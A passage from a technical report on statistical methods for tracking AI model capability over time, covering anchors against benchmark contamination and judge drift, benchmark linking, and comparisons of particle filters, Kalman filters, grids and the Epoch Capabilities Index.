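The readings can be used to estimate the ratio itself, but the estimate improves slowly as they accumulate. With four readings, the standard error on capability's share of the movement is about 0.28, which is too large to tell a share of 80% from one of 50%.

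A degenerate particle filter can make too little use of an anchor. Just before a reading, the standard deviation of capability should be 0.27, and the filter should move its estimate 65% of the way towards the reading. If resampling has left copies of one history with a standard deviation of only 0.09, the filter moves 17% of the way, because it understates the uncertainty in its estimate. An evaluator who suspects degeneracy should rerun the filter on the stored scores with the anchor included.

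### What three kinds of anchor can detect

In the revised model, bias is the sum of contamination (g) and scoring changes (s). Each practical anchor isolates a different part.

| Anchor | What it holds fixed | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers with human labels | The answers and their correct marks | A change of judge | Contamination, harness, token budget |
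| Frozen open-weight models, run again | The model under test | A change of judge, harness, budget or items | Contamination of newer models |
| Fresh or secret items | The model's lack of exposure to the questions | Contamination | Scoring changes that affect old and new items alike |

#### Stored answers

Having the old and new judges mark the same answers gives a more precise comparison than having them mark separate samples. Suppose the new judge changes the verdict on 20 of 200 stored answers, 14 from wrong to right and 6 from right to wrong. The score rises by 4 percentage points with a standard error of 2.2 points, whereas two separate samples of 200 answers would give a standard error of 4.9 points. At a score of 60% on the running model's curve, this rise corresponds to a shift of 0.23 logits with a standard error of 0.13. These two logit values define the anchor's likelihood for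 the change in s.

Human labels show which judge is closer to the truth. But the comparison covers only the kinds of answers that were stored, so a judge that underrates a newer model's style may still grade every stored answer correctly.

#### Frozen models

An evaluator who has downloaded a model's weights can run exactly the same model years later. A provider's promise to keep a snapshot fixed does not guarantee this. If the downloaded model's score changes by more than chance would explain, something in the test has changed. Rerunning the model checks every step from the questions to the marking, including the harness, which is skipped when stored answers are marked again.

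The shift measured on a frozen model may differ in size from the shift on a frontier model. For example, if the frozen model makes little use of extra tokens, its score would not reflect most of the effect of a larger token budget. Measuring several frozen models that behave differently would at least show how much the effect varies.

Retesting frozen models also cannot reveal contamination in newer ones. If contamination and scoring changes each contribute half of the bias variance, using frozen models to measure the scoring half perfectly every month reduces the standard deviation of capability at 24 months only from 0.44 to 0.33.

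#### Fresh items

Fresh items measure θ + s because a model cannot have memorised them. Their difficulty is unknown at first, and an error of half a logit in estimating it causes an equal error in the capability estimate. Frozen models tested on both sets can place the fresh items on the old benchmark's difficulty scale. The best models for this finished training before the old benchmark was published, so they were trained on neither set.

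Suppose such a model scores 60% on the old items and 55% on the fresh ones. The fresh items are then 0.20 logits harder on the plain logistic curve. A new model scores 85% on the old items and 78% on the fresh ones, a gap of 0.47 logits. The difference between the two gaps, 0.26 logits, is the estimated contamination.

With 200 items in each set, that estimate has a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. Using ten frozen models instead of one would reduce the standard error only to 0.27, because most of the error comes from the new model's answers. Using about 2,000 items per set would reduce it to 0.10.

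Together, these measurements separate the three unknowns, θ, g and s. The benchmark depends on θ + g + s, fresh items on θ + s, and frozen models on s. The coefficient rows are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1), which form a matrix of rank three. Stored answers can then be used to split s into the part due to the judge and the part due to the rest of the test.

### A monitor for a changed judge

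*Who Drifted*, published in June 2026, works out the stored-answer anchor in detail. It considers a company that continuously monitors an AI product. A cheap judge marks every answer, a stronger judge marks a sample, and an alarm goes off when quality appears to fall in some topic. If the stronger judge has changed, the alarm may be false.

The remedy is a set of 200 human-labeled answers chosen before monitoring begins. After every fifth item in the stream, the current strong judge scores a randomly selected answer from this set. The monitor records the gap between the judge's score and the human label and compares it with the average gap at the start. A change in the product cannot affect these gaps, because the stored answers never change.

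#### The betting guarantee

The monitor accumulates evidence by betting. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each anchor reading, multiplies it by

1 + λ · (starting average gap − new gap)

The stake λ may depend only on earlier readings. This version of the bet wins when the judge gets harsher, and a second version with the opposite sign wins when the judge gets more lenient. If the judge has not changed, the bet is fair, so the expected wealth stays at 1 and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The monitor places ten such bets, one in each direction for each of five marking criteria, and raises an alarm when the wealth from any of them reaches 100. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, however long the monitor runs and however often someone checks it.

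Most dashboards use a simpler test. After each new reading, they compare the recent average gap with the starting average and raise an alarm if the difference is significant at the 5% level. Each comparison has a small chance of error, but a stream of 1,200 items has 240 readings, so the chance of at least one false alarm is much higher. In the paper's experiments, this procedure raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing changed, compared with 3% for the betting monitor.

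#### The race between two alarms

When the quality alarm goes off, the monitor attributes it to a change in the judge if the anchor alarm has already gone off or does so within a set number of items, called the guard window. Otherwise, it attributes the alarm to a change in the product. A changed judge can set off both alarms, so correct attribution depends on how quickly the anchor alarm goes off.

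The experiments used streams of 1,200 chatbot answers, with a change after the first 300, and were repeated 60 times. In one experiment, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Number of anchors | Frequency of anchor readings | Detected, chatbot answers | Detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | every 20th item | 7% | 7% |
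| 150 | every 8th item | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | every 5th item | 100% | 83% |

The 100% is 60 of 60 runs. Another comparison in the paper gives 97%, apparently because it excludes alarms that came before the change. Detection was slow, with a median delay of 498 items. The monitor never attributed this change to the product, but this is a weak test of attribution because the quality alarm responds only to falling scores and the new judge was more lenient.

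A stricter marking prompt was a better test because it lowered most scores and so could set off the quality alarm. With 200 anchors and a guard window of 50 items, the monitor wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 29 of 120 runs. A window of 300 items cut this to 10. On the summaries, the stricter prompt lowered scores more, which set off the anchor alarm sooner, and the longer window cut the errors from 5 to none.

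Anchors that respond slowly can lead to a wrong diagnosis as well as a late alarm. In a simulation that lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, the sparse set of 50 anchors took a median of 420 items to raise an alarm, and the full set took 120. With the sparse set, the monitor detected a change in all 60 runs in which only the judge had changed, but attributed it to the product in 48 of them. Sampling the strong judge more often made such errors more common because it made the quality alarm go off earlier.

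In a monthly tracker, the evaluator can avoid this race by having the judge mark all the stored answers again before using the month's score. The bias estimate is then up to date when the weights change.

#### How the guarantee differs from a posterior

The guarantee limits how often an unchanged judge sets off an alarm. It needs no prior and no model of how judges change, but it does not give the probability that an alarm is correct. Suppose the monitor detects 97% of changes and raises false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams. An alarm is then correct 97% of the time if the judge changes in half of all streams, but only about 40% of the time if it changes in one stream in 50.

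A particle filter does give this probability, along with the likely size of the change, and it can pass both to the capability estimate. Its results depend on the assumed jump rate and on having enough particles, and it doesn't guarantee a false alarm rate if those assumptions are wrong. The two methods complement each other because the filter can use the anchor gaps as a likelihood, and the betting monitor can check, without the filter's assumptions, whether the judge has changed.

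The monitor also attributes the alarms to the judge when both go off close together, even if the product got worse at the same time. The paper's justification is that a changed judge makes the quality alarm untrustworthy. A tracker can allow for both causes, since its particles can represent a change in the judge and the product together.

### Linking two versions of a benchmark

When a new version of a benchmark replaces the old one, models tested on both serve as the anchor. If every model's score moves by the same number of logits, the change is a step in s. If the gaps between models also change, the response curve has a new slope, and subtracting a constant will not correct for the difference.

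Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited how well public records support such links. He fitted a straight line to the scores of the models that two versions have in common:

new score = α + β · old score

Here β is the slope of the line, which is 1 for a pure shift, and both scores are on a chosen scale.

The nonprofit evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Seven models have results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1, which links the two series. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new version against the old is 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling on the old version therefore corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, and five doublings, a factor of 32, correspond to a factor of about 65. An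 evaluator who joined the two series with a constant correction would mistake part of this difference in scale for faster progress.

The slope stays between 1.126 and 1.275 when any one model is left out. But with seven models, the interval includes a stretch too small to matter much. The fit also treats the old scores as exact, and independent errors in them would make the slope too low.

The other link connects MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Six models have scores on both. The slope of the link depends on the scale.

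| Scale | Slope |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.976 |
| Probit (based on the normal distribution) | 1.043 |
| Percentage points | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 |

On the logit scale, the change looks like a pure shift, which is consistent with the running model. But in percentage points, the same six models are about 31% further apart on the new test. The interval for the logit slope, 0.793 to 1.159, does not rule out a sizeable stretch. MMLU-Pro also requires more reasoning, so a model that improves mainly at reasoning would gain more on it.

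With either link, an evaluator can reliably detect a slope only if it differs from 1 by at least about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference with an 80% chance of success would take 31 common models for the METR link and 23 for the MMLU link, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. Choosing models with a wider range of scores would help, because doubling the spread reduces the slope's standard error as much as quadrupling the number of models.

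Open-weight models would be the most useful references, but none of the 35 among the 62 systems in Costa's audit has a METR time horizon. The audit covers selected notable systems, so these proportions may not hold for all models. Costa recommends repeatedly testing a fixed panel of open-weight models, which would provide the frozen reference described above.

### Putting new items on an old scale

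Educational testers face the same problem every year because they cannot reuse a whole exam. They solve it by including some old items in the new test, a method called equating. Suppose ten shared items have an average difficulty of 0.2 on the old scale and −0.1 when the testers analyse the new test by itself. Adding 0.3 to every difficulty and ability from the new analysis puts them on the old scale.

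The shared items have to stay equally difficult over time. If each item's difficulty drifts independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, the link has an error of 0.09 logits with ten items and 0.03 with a hundred. Testing more people or models does not reduce this error.

#### The 1986 reading anomaly

A test can reuse its questions and still not repeat the same measurement. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American students. The results suggested that reading had fallen substantially among 9- and 17-year-olds but improved slightly among 13-year-olds. The fall surprised officials so much that they delayed the results, as Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*.

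An expert panel blamed the decline in NAEP reading scores between 1984 and 1986 on changes in the test's design and administration. Rothman (1988) reports in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* that one panel member, the Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, disagreed and argued that the declines were real. The scores from those two years alone could not settle the dispute, because either a harder test or weaker readers would lower them.

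In 1988, NAEP gave the 1984 and 1986 versions of its test side by side. Comparable groups of students tested in the same year should have the same average ability, so a difference between their results must come from the test. Education Week (1990) reported that scores had rebounded and that old questions had appeared in a new context in 1986. It also quoted the lesson that a measure should be kept the same when it is used to measure change.

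NAEP took a similar precaution on a larger scale. When it redesigned its tests in 1984, it kept a smaller version of the old design running in parallel because it was unclear whether the new results could be compared with earlier ones, according to the National Assessment Governing Board. An AI evaluator can do the same by keeping the old harness, judge and prompts working and running a few models through both set-ups after every change.

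#### Fixed-parameter calibration

*Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) applies equating to language models. It fits an item response model to a first dataset and selects representative items as anchors. When a new dataset arrives, it estimates the new items' parameters while keeping the anchors' parameters fixed. The usual alternative is to re-estimate all the parameters together, which shifts the scale and makes earlier capability estimates hard to compare with new ones.

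They tested the method with 395 models on six datasets and with 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchors per dataset, its predictions of a model's full score were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. On the six datasets, the predicted ranking of models had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ranking, compared with 0.91 for a simple random sample of 100 items. On MMLU, both correlations were 0.98.

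How much those few points matter to a tracker depends on the score. On the plain logistic curve, an error of 2.5 points is about 0.10 logits at a score of 60% but 0.44 at 94%.

Choosing anchors that cover the whole range of items worked much better than choosing those that best separate strong from weak models. On the six datasets, 25 reference models were too few for stable results and about 100 were enough.

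The experiments added existing datasets in random order, so they did not test whether the anchors keep their difficulty over the years. If an old anchor leaks, it becomes easier for newer models while its recorded difficulty stays the same. The calibration then overestimates those models' capability.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that a scale joining many benchmarks can be shifted or stretched without changing any predicted score. It therefore fixes the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. This makes the numbers comparable between fits, but it does not prevent contamination of WinoGrande itself.

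### Reference instruments in weather forecasting

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts re-estimates the biases of its satellite instruments in every analysis cycle, typically every 12 hours (ECMWF, 2020). Because its forecasting model is biased too, the centre also needs anchors, which are observations that it does not correct in this way.

One source of reference measurements is radio occultation, which measures how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites. *Operational assimilation of GPS radio occultation measurements at ECMWF* (Healy, 2007) reports that ECMWF began using such measurements from a new group of satellites in December 2006, without bias correction. Weather balloons are the other main source.

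Adding anchors keeps helping even when there are already many. *GNSS radio occultation constellation observing system experiments* compared forecasts that used 0, 5, 33, 67 and 100% of the radio occultation data available in the summer of 2008. The correction of the forecasting model's apparent bias was still growing as the share reached 100%.

Fowler and colleagues give a formula for how an anchor changes the treatment of a biased observation. Let B_θ and B_b be the prior variances of capability and bias, R_k the error variance of the benchmark and R the error variance of the anchor. In the tracker's notation, the share of a benchmark surprise that goes to bias when the anchor reads exactly as predicted is

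B_b (B_θ + R) / (B_θ R + (B_θ + R)(B_b + R_k))

With one-month steps and a 500-item test on the plain logistic curve, the filter attributes 17% of the surprise in a score to bias without an anchor, 26% with an anchor whose standard error is 0.2, and 56% with a perfect anchor. It attributes the rest to capability or to chance variation in the score.

They also find that an anchor late in the analysis period gives more information about the bias that has built up by then, and so improves the correction of the biased instruments. But if the forecasting model is wrong, a precise late anchor can distort the estimate of the state at the start of the period. Capability tracking involves a similar trade-off. A reading just before a deployment decision is the most useful for it, but if the assumed drift rates are wrong, smoothing may spread the correction over the wrong months.

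*The effective use of anchor observations in variational bias correction* (Francis, Fowler and colleagues, 2023) shows that anchors work best when they observe the same variables as the biased instruments. Otherwise the correction depends on how strongly errors in the different variables are correlated. In model evaluation, fresh mathematics problems are therefore a poor anchor for a programming benchmark unless the two abilities change together.

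### How anchors fail

#### Leakage

A secret item is exposed once an evaluator sends it to a provider's servers, and repeated use increases the exposure. Suppose leaks inflate the six-monthly anchor reading by 0.1 logits the first time, 0.2 the second, and so on. A tracker that treats the anchor as unbiased will overestimate capability by 0.35 logits after two years but report a standard deviation of 0.16.

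It is safer to model the anchor as having a small drifting bias. If that bias drifts with a variance of 0.001 a month, even an anchor with unlimited items, read every month, leaves the estimate of capability with a standard deviation of 0.15 after two years and 0.33 after ten. The uncertainty still grows, but much more slowly than without an anchor. Replacing some of the items at each reading would limit the leak but add a new linking error each time.

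Weather forecasters face a version of this problem. Francis and colleagues note that sunlight and infrared radiation bias most balloon measurements, so forecasters correct them before using them as anchors. Forecasters also treat some satellite channels as unbiased, sometimes wrongly.

#### Too few anchors, or anchors in the wrong place

A large anchor set can still carry little information about a model's ability, because an item three logits too easy for the model carries less than a fifth of the information of a well-matched one. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) finds that ability estimates become imprecise when a model falls outside the range of the models used for calibration. It generates new items near the limit of the model's ability and links them to the existing scale. Tracking a frontier model will require new items regularly, because the model keeps improving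 beyond the range of the old anchors.

Reference models can be badly matched too. In some evaluations, a judge compares each model's answers with those of one fixed reference model. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tested 22 reference models in more than 850,000 comparisons. OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of 750 questions, so with o3 as the reference, those questions did not help distinguish the other models. The choice of reference affected the reliability of the results about as much as the choice of judge. A mid-ranked reference works better, but a model that is mid-ranked today will be weak in a year or two.

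Changing an anchor item's position in a test can be enough to make it unreliable as a reference. The Buros Institute investigated Florida's 2006 reading test for third-graders, in which the anchor items had changed position. It found no suitable formula to adjust for the change and advised against rescoring the test. An evaluator who places old items in a longer prompt or a new harness may have the same problem.

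#### Ageing labels

Human labels reflect the standards people held when they wrote them. If people later expect more of a good answer and a new judge reflects this, it will disagree more with the old labels. *Who Drifted* notes that its monitor would still report the disagreement correctly, but that blaming the judge would be less justified. It recommends having people relabel the anchors periodically.

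New labels move the reference point, so the evaluator has to measure the shift by comparing old and new labels on the same answers. If each comparison has an independent error of 0.05 logits, ten successive comparisons have a combined error of about 0.16 logits, as much as the tracker's uncertainty just after an anchor reading.

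## Particle filters compared with other ways of tracking capability

A model tested once a month produces 24 scores in two years, and in the running model those scores depend on a single hidden number, θ + b. A problem this small does not need a particle filter, because simpler methods give the same answer without random error. The choice becomes harder when there are many models, many benchmarks or a continuous stream of results. Numbers without a named source are again calculated from the illustrative values.

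### One model and one benchmark

#### An exact grid

The simplest alternative is to divide the range of θ + b into a grid, for example 301 values from −5 to 10 in increments of 0.05, and give each value its own probability. Every month the program spreads the probabilities out according to the random step and then applies the usual Bayesian update. If the starting point is known, the share formula converts θ + b into an estimate of capability and its uncertainty.

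One update takes about 90,000 multiplications, so it is almost instantaneous. The grid has no particles to lose and returns the same answer on every run. It can also represent a lopsided or two-peaked distribution, and adding jumps only changes how the probabilities spread.

The drawback is that the grid grows quickly with the number of unknowns. With 100 values each for capability, contamination and scoring bias, it has a million cells, which is manageable. Tracking capability and a separate bias for each of ten benchmarks would take 100¹¹, or 10²², cells, more than any computer can store.

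#### Kalman-type filters

A Kalman-type filter stores only an average and a variance for each unknown, plus the correlations between them.

The extended Kalman filter's straight-line approximation works well in the middle of the response curve. If θ + b was exactly 0 in March and takes only normal steps, April's 381 correct answers out of 500 give an exact posterior with a mean of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.11. The filter gives 0.70 and 0.11.

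The filter is much less accurate near the ceiling. Suppose the evaluator expects a new version's θ + b to be about 3, with a standard deviation of 1, and the version gets 470 of 500 items right. The exact posterior has a mean of 3.95 and a standard deviation of 0.58, while the filter gives 3.64 and 0.36. The exact probability that θ + b exceeds 5 is about 5%, but the filter puts it at about one in 10,000 because a single normal distribution cannot represent such a lopsided posterior.

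Jumps cause a similar problem, because one normal distribution cannot represent two rival explanations. The usual solution is to run a separate Kalman filter for each possible pattern of jumps. With one kind of jump, there are about 17 million patterns after 24 months, so the program has to drop or merge the unlikely ones.

#### Refitting the whole record

The evaluator can also fit all the scores together every month, for example by Markov chain Monte Carlo. A batch fit automatically revises past estimates. The revisions to θ + b are minor, since later scores reduce the standard deviation of a past value only from 0.11 to 0.10.

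Revising earlier estimates matters more when an anchor arrives. Suppose the benchmark has unlimited items, the starting bias is known, and an anchor with a standard error of 0.2 logits is 0.4 logits below the predicted capability in month 12. The estimate for month 12 should fall by 0.28 logits and the estimate for month 6 by 0.14. A batch fit makes both corrections. A grid or Kalman filter can make them with one backward pass through its stored results, but a particle filter needs backward sampling to make them reliably.

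| Method | Accuracy | Cost | Jumps and ceilings | Past estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman-type filter | Good in the middle of the curve | Very low, even with hundreds of unknowns | Poor, unless several filters run side by side | Revised by a backward pass |
| Exact grid | Limited only by the grid spacing | Multiplies with every added unknown | Handles both | Revised by a backward pass |
| Batch refit | Exact if the sampler runs long enough | Grows with the record at every refit | Handles both, but the sampler may miss a second peak | Revised at every refit |
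| Particle filter | Random error, worse after surprises | Proportional to the number of particles | Handles both if enough particles land in the right place | Unreliable without backward sampling |

### A direct test on sports results

The closest direct comparison of these methods comes from sport, where a player's skill changes over time and can only be inferred from match results. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) compared six rating methods on women's professional tennis, English Premier League football and professional chess.

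Elo, the traditional chess rating, keeps one number per player and adjusts it after each match in proportion to how surprising the result was. Glicko adds a measure of uncertainty. The other four methods use an explicit state-space model in which skill follows a random walk. The extended Kalman filter and TrueSkill2, developed for online games, describe skill with a normal distribution. The sequential Monte Carlo method is a bootstrap filter. The discrete method allows only a fixed number of skill levels, so it is effectively a grid.

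They tuned each method on three years of matches and tested it on the following year. The table gives each method's average −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the actual result, so lower is better. Treating all outcomes as equally likely would score 0.693 in tennis, which has no draws, and 1.099 in the other two sports, which do.

| Method | Tennis | Football | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
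| Elo, with an extension for draws | 0.636 | 0.973 | 1.001 |
| Glicko | 0.636 | – | – |
| Extended Kalman filter | 0.635 | 0.965 | 0.972 |
| TrueSkill2 | 0.668 | 0.961 | 0.978 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 0.639 | 0.962 | 0.974 |
| Discrete | 0.636 | 0.961 | 0.976 |

The particle filter was never the best method, though it was always close. Duffield and colleagues conclude that methods with an explicit model significantly outperform Elo and Glicko. The chess and football results support this, but in tennis Elo and Glicko did as well as the best of the other methods. Even in chess, the typical probability given to the actual result rose only from 36.8% with Elo to 37.8% with the extended Kalman filter.

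A better description of the data helped more than a better algorithm. The discrete method's score on the football data improved from 0.961 to 0.954 (lower is better) when it used the number of goals instead of only who won, while the four model-based methods differed by at most 0.004. The equivalent for a capability tracker would be to use answers to individual items instead of one overall score.

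TrueSkill2's poor result in tennis probably comes from its parameter estimates. Duffield and colleagues found that its normal approximation distorted the likelihood, so the search missed the best drift rate and starting spread. The particle and discrete methods both found them, although the particle filter's likelihood was noisy because every run used new random draws. The discrete method computes the likelihood without random error.

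They recommend the extended Kalman filter when speed matters most and the discrete method when robustness and flexibility do. With a fixed number of players in a match, an extended Kalman update takes a constant amount of computation. The particle filter's computation grows in proportion to the number of particles, and the discrete method's grows with the square of the number of skill levels.

#### The approximation for many players

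All six methods can handle many players because they treat the players' skills as independent. Before a match, the particle filter pairs each particle for one player with a particle for the opponent. It weights the pairs by how likely they make the result, resamples them and separates them. The computation needed for a match therefore does not depend on how many other players there are, but the filter discards the correlation that the match created between the two skills.

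An evaluator could apply the same method to AI by treating a benchmark as the opponent. That would be a serious mistake if the benchmark's bias drifts, because the method ignores the correlation between capability and bias, which reflects the fact that a higher capability would require a lower bias to explain the same scores. Suppose a filter tracks capability and bias under the running model with unlimited items, but treats them as independent after every score. Its standard deviation for capability levels off at 0.14 logits, but after 24 months the standard deviation of its actual errors is about 0.46 logits.

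The sports test also leaves out the hardest part of tracking capability. Its model has no measurement bias, and match results show only differences in skill. If every player improved by the same amount, the results would stay the same.

### Dynamic item response models

#### Uncertain item difficulty

The reading model of Wang and colleagues deals with a problem that fresh benchmark items also have. Their software created each question by removing a word from an article and offering four choices. Another student who chose the same article got different questions, so there was almost never a second answer from which to estimate an item's difficulty. They therefore took the average difficulty from an automatic measure of the article's complexity and let each item vary around it:

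item difficulty = article difficulty + random deviation

The deviation is normal with a mean of zero and a known variance. If its standard deviation is one logit, averaging over the unknown deviations makes the response curve about 17% flatter at its midpoint. Each answer then gives slightly less information about ability, but this adds no lasting bias. An error in the article's average difficulty would be worse because it carries over directly into the ability estimate, as it does with fresh benchmark items.

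The model also takes the rate at which growth slows as ability rises from earlier experiments. It counts at most 14 days of growth between tests, since a student may not improve over a long holiday. All students share one variance for the random steps in ability, because a separate variance for each student would be hard to distinguish from the daily effects if tests were equally spaced.

For the retrospective growth curves, the program uses a change of variable to make the steps in ability linear. It then samples a student's whole history in one block, working forwards through the tests and then backwards. This batch fit contains a filter, so batch methods and filters are not entirely separate.

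#### Smooth trajectories

In *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model*, Chen, Montgomery and Garnett (2025) question the use of a random walk. Its prior variance keeps growing, which they say can produce extreme estimates late in a series. Their example is a widely used ideology score for US Supreme Court justices, which can become extreme at the end of a justice's career.

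One model replaces the random walk with a Gaussian process, which specifies how strongly the values at any two dates are correlated. The prior variance is the same at every date, and the trajectory is smooth. The model also allows flexible response curves and is fitted jointly by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It has been applied to public opinion on the economy and to the positions of members of Congress on abortion.

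A smooth trajectory suits political views better than a served AI model. With an overall standard deviation of one logit and correlations that fade over about six months, the typical monthly change is 0.21 logits, almost the same as in the running model. But consecutive monthly changes have a correlation of 0.86, so the smooth-trajectory model would spread a sudden update over several months. Its trajectories also tend to return to a fixed average, which is a poor assumption for the frontier because it keeps rising, but may be reasonable for some kinds of bias.

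Smoothing uses later observations to estimate an earlier state, even when the state follows a random walk. Chen and colleagues also argue that a random walk makes this hard, but that is true of filtering rather than smoothing.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known long-run measure of AI capability uses neither a filter nor a dynamic model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which fits one equation to the scores of many models on many benchmarks:

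score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope of the benchmark's response curve. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope, all constant over time. The paper fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by least squares, which took a few seconds. The scores covered about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

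The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), even though the fit does not use release dates. A gain of 0.55 units is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With a change of pace in April 2024, the estimated rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95.

This speed-up is weaker evidence than it looks. In simulations with no acceleration, the paper's test, designed to detect at least a doubling of the rate, raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Even if the test caught every real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of a real acceleration by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6.

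#### Where a drifting bias would go

The equation has no term for bias that changes over time, so if one benchmark leaks, some of the drift becomes unexplained error and some of it raises the estimated capability of newer models. For a model with scores on four equally informative benchmarks, a bias of 0.4 units on one of them raises its estimated capability by about 0.1 units.

Any bias that all benchmarks share is counted entirely as capability. If that bias grew by 0.1 units a year, a true capability growth rate of 0.45 units a year would appear as 0.55.

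The bias can also spread to sound benchmarks. Suppose the models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one have inflated scores on the old one, so their estimated capability is 0.2 units too high. The fit will then overestimate the new benchmark's difficulty by 0.2. Estimates for later models tested only on the new benchmark will also be 0.2 too high, although their own scores are unbiased. The effect is smaller if other benchmarks link the two generations.

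The paper tested for one form of this problem by comparing benchmarks on which leading companies publish results with those on which they do not. Capability was only 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. This result is reassuring about bias specific to well-known benchmarks, but the comparison could not detect bias common to both groups.

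Epoch AI acknowledges in its description of the index that companies can optimise for particular benchmarks, so the index may overestimate some models. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model and adds its own tests, which reduces the effect of companies publishing only their best scores. It also refits the index jointly as data arrive, so an old model's value can change even when nobody has retested it. Evaluators who base decisions on the index should therefore save the values used for each decision.

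#### The case for a simple static model

The paper uses this form to test whether the simplest method of combining benchmarks gives useful results, since such methods were largely untested. The resulting rankings broadly match users' experience. The capability values explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. The method needs only overall scores, which are available for many benchmarks that publish no item-level results.

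Leaving time out also helps when studying trends. Nothing in the equation requires capability to rise steadily, so the steady rise is a finding. In the running model, by contrast, the estimated gain depends heavily on the assumed drift rates.

For the frontier, it is also better to assume that each version's capability is constant than that it follows a random walk, since a fixed version does not change. The static model's weakness is that it assumes benchmarks do not change either. A sensible extension would keep each version's capability constant and let the benchmark biases drift. Epoch AI lists as future work better infrastructure for comparing scores on equal terms, which would reduce the drift itself.

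#### One number or several

A 2026 Bayesian extension of the index estimates four abilities for each model, labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. Benchmarks differ in how much they depend on each ability. The extension also reports the uncertainty of each ability estimate and predicts held-out scores better than a single index does.

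The scores alone could not support this much detail. Only about 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs settled on different sets of abilities. The method needed additional assumptions, including a mild expectation that each new release in a model family improves on the last. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed some models and human comparison groups differently while fitting the scores equally well.

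The assumption about releases works like a system equation, so if contamination also grows with each release, the extension will tend to count the inflated scores as the assumed improvement. The extension also has a guessing floor for each benchmark but no ceiling, so it can fit a benchmark with faulty items as an extremely hard one.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested how much a single number leaves out. He took scores from July 2026 for 421 model configurations, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two configurations. The main analysis used the 96 configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks. Standard tests supported a single common factor. He extracted three anyway, and the strongest accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. Release date explained about half of the variation in that factor.

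A model with several factors predicted scores on the four benchmarks of professional and agentic work slightly better than a single index did. It reduced squared error by 0.037, on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1, but the single index did better with a different family of prediction methods. A single index is therefore a good summary, but some of the bias a tracker estimates for a benchmark may be a real difference in skill.

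### Fitting item response models to few AI models

Grids, batch fits and particle filters all need response curves, which are harder to estimate from AI results than from human tests. This is because school tests have thousands of students and perhaps fifty questions, while AI benchmarks have thousands of questions and far fewer models, whose abilities often cluster.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated this situation under 18,000 conditions, using item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. They compared four estimation tools. Classical methods could become too slow to run on large benchmarks. Faster tools could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

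A particle filter has the same problem, since adding particles cannot correct a wrong slope or difficulty. One model's monthly scores contain too little information to estimate the curves, so the evaluator has to estimate them from a larger set of models and account for the uncertainty of those estimates in the tracker.

*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for small samples, under particular conditions. It simulated leaderboards with 15 models and 6 scaffolds (harnesses for coding agents). Each leaderboard had 200 or 500 tasks and results for 30% or 60% of the 90 possible model-scaffold pairs. The table gives the correlation between estimated and true effects.

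| How differently models respond to the same scaffold | Model effects | Scaffold effects |
|---|---|---|
| Little (standard deviation 0.3) | 0.97 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| Strongly (standard deviation 1.0) | 0.82 to 0.84 | 0.57 to 0.81 |

An evaluator can measure the effect of a harness with only a few models if several of them run on several harnesses and the effect is similar for all models. The estimate is much worse when the effect differs between models, as the effect of larger token budgets does for real models.

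### When a particle filter is worth using

#### Many models and benchmarks

An extended Kalman filter can suit a problem with many unknowns better than a particle filter. With 200 fixed model versions and 40 benchmarks, each with its own drifting bias, a grid is impossible and a plain particle filter would collapse. An extended Kalman filter needs to store only 240 means and a table of 57,600 variances and covariances, which is small enough that it does not have to treat capability and bias as independent. It is a good first choice if most scores are well below their ceilings and changes are small, with an occasional batch fit to check it.

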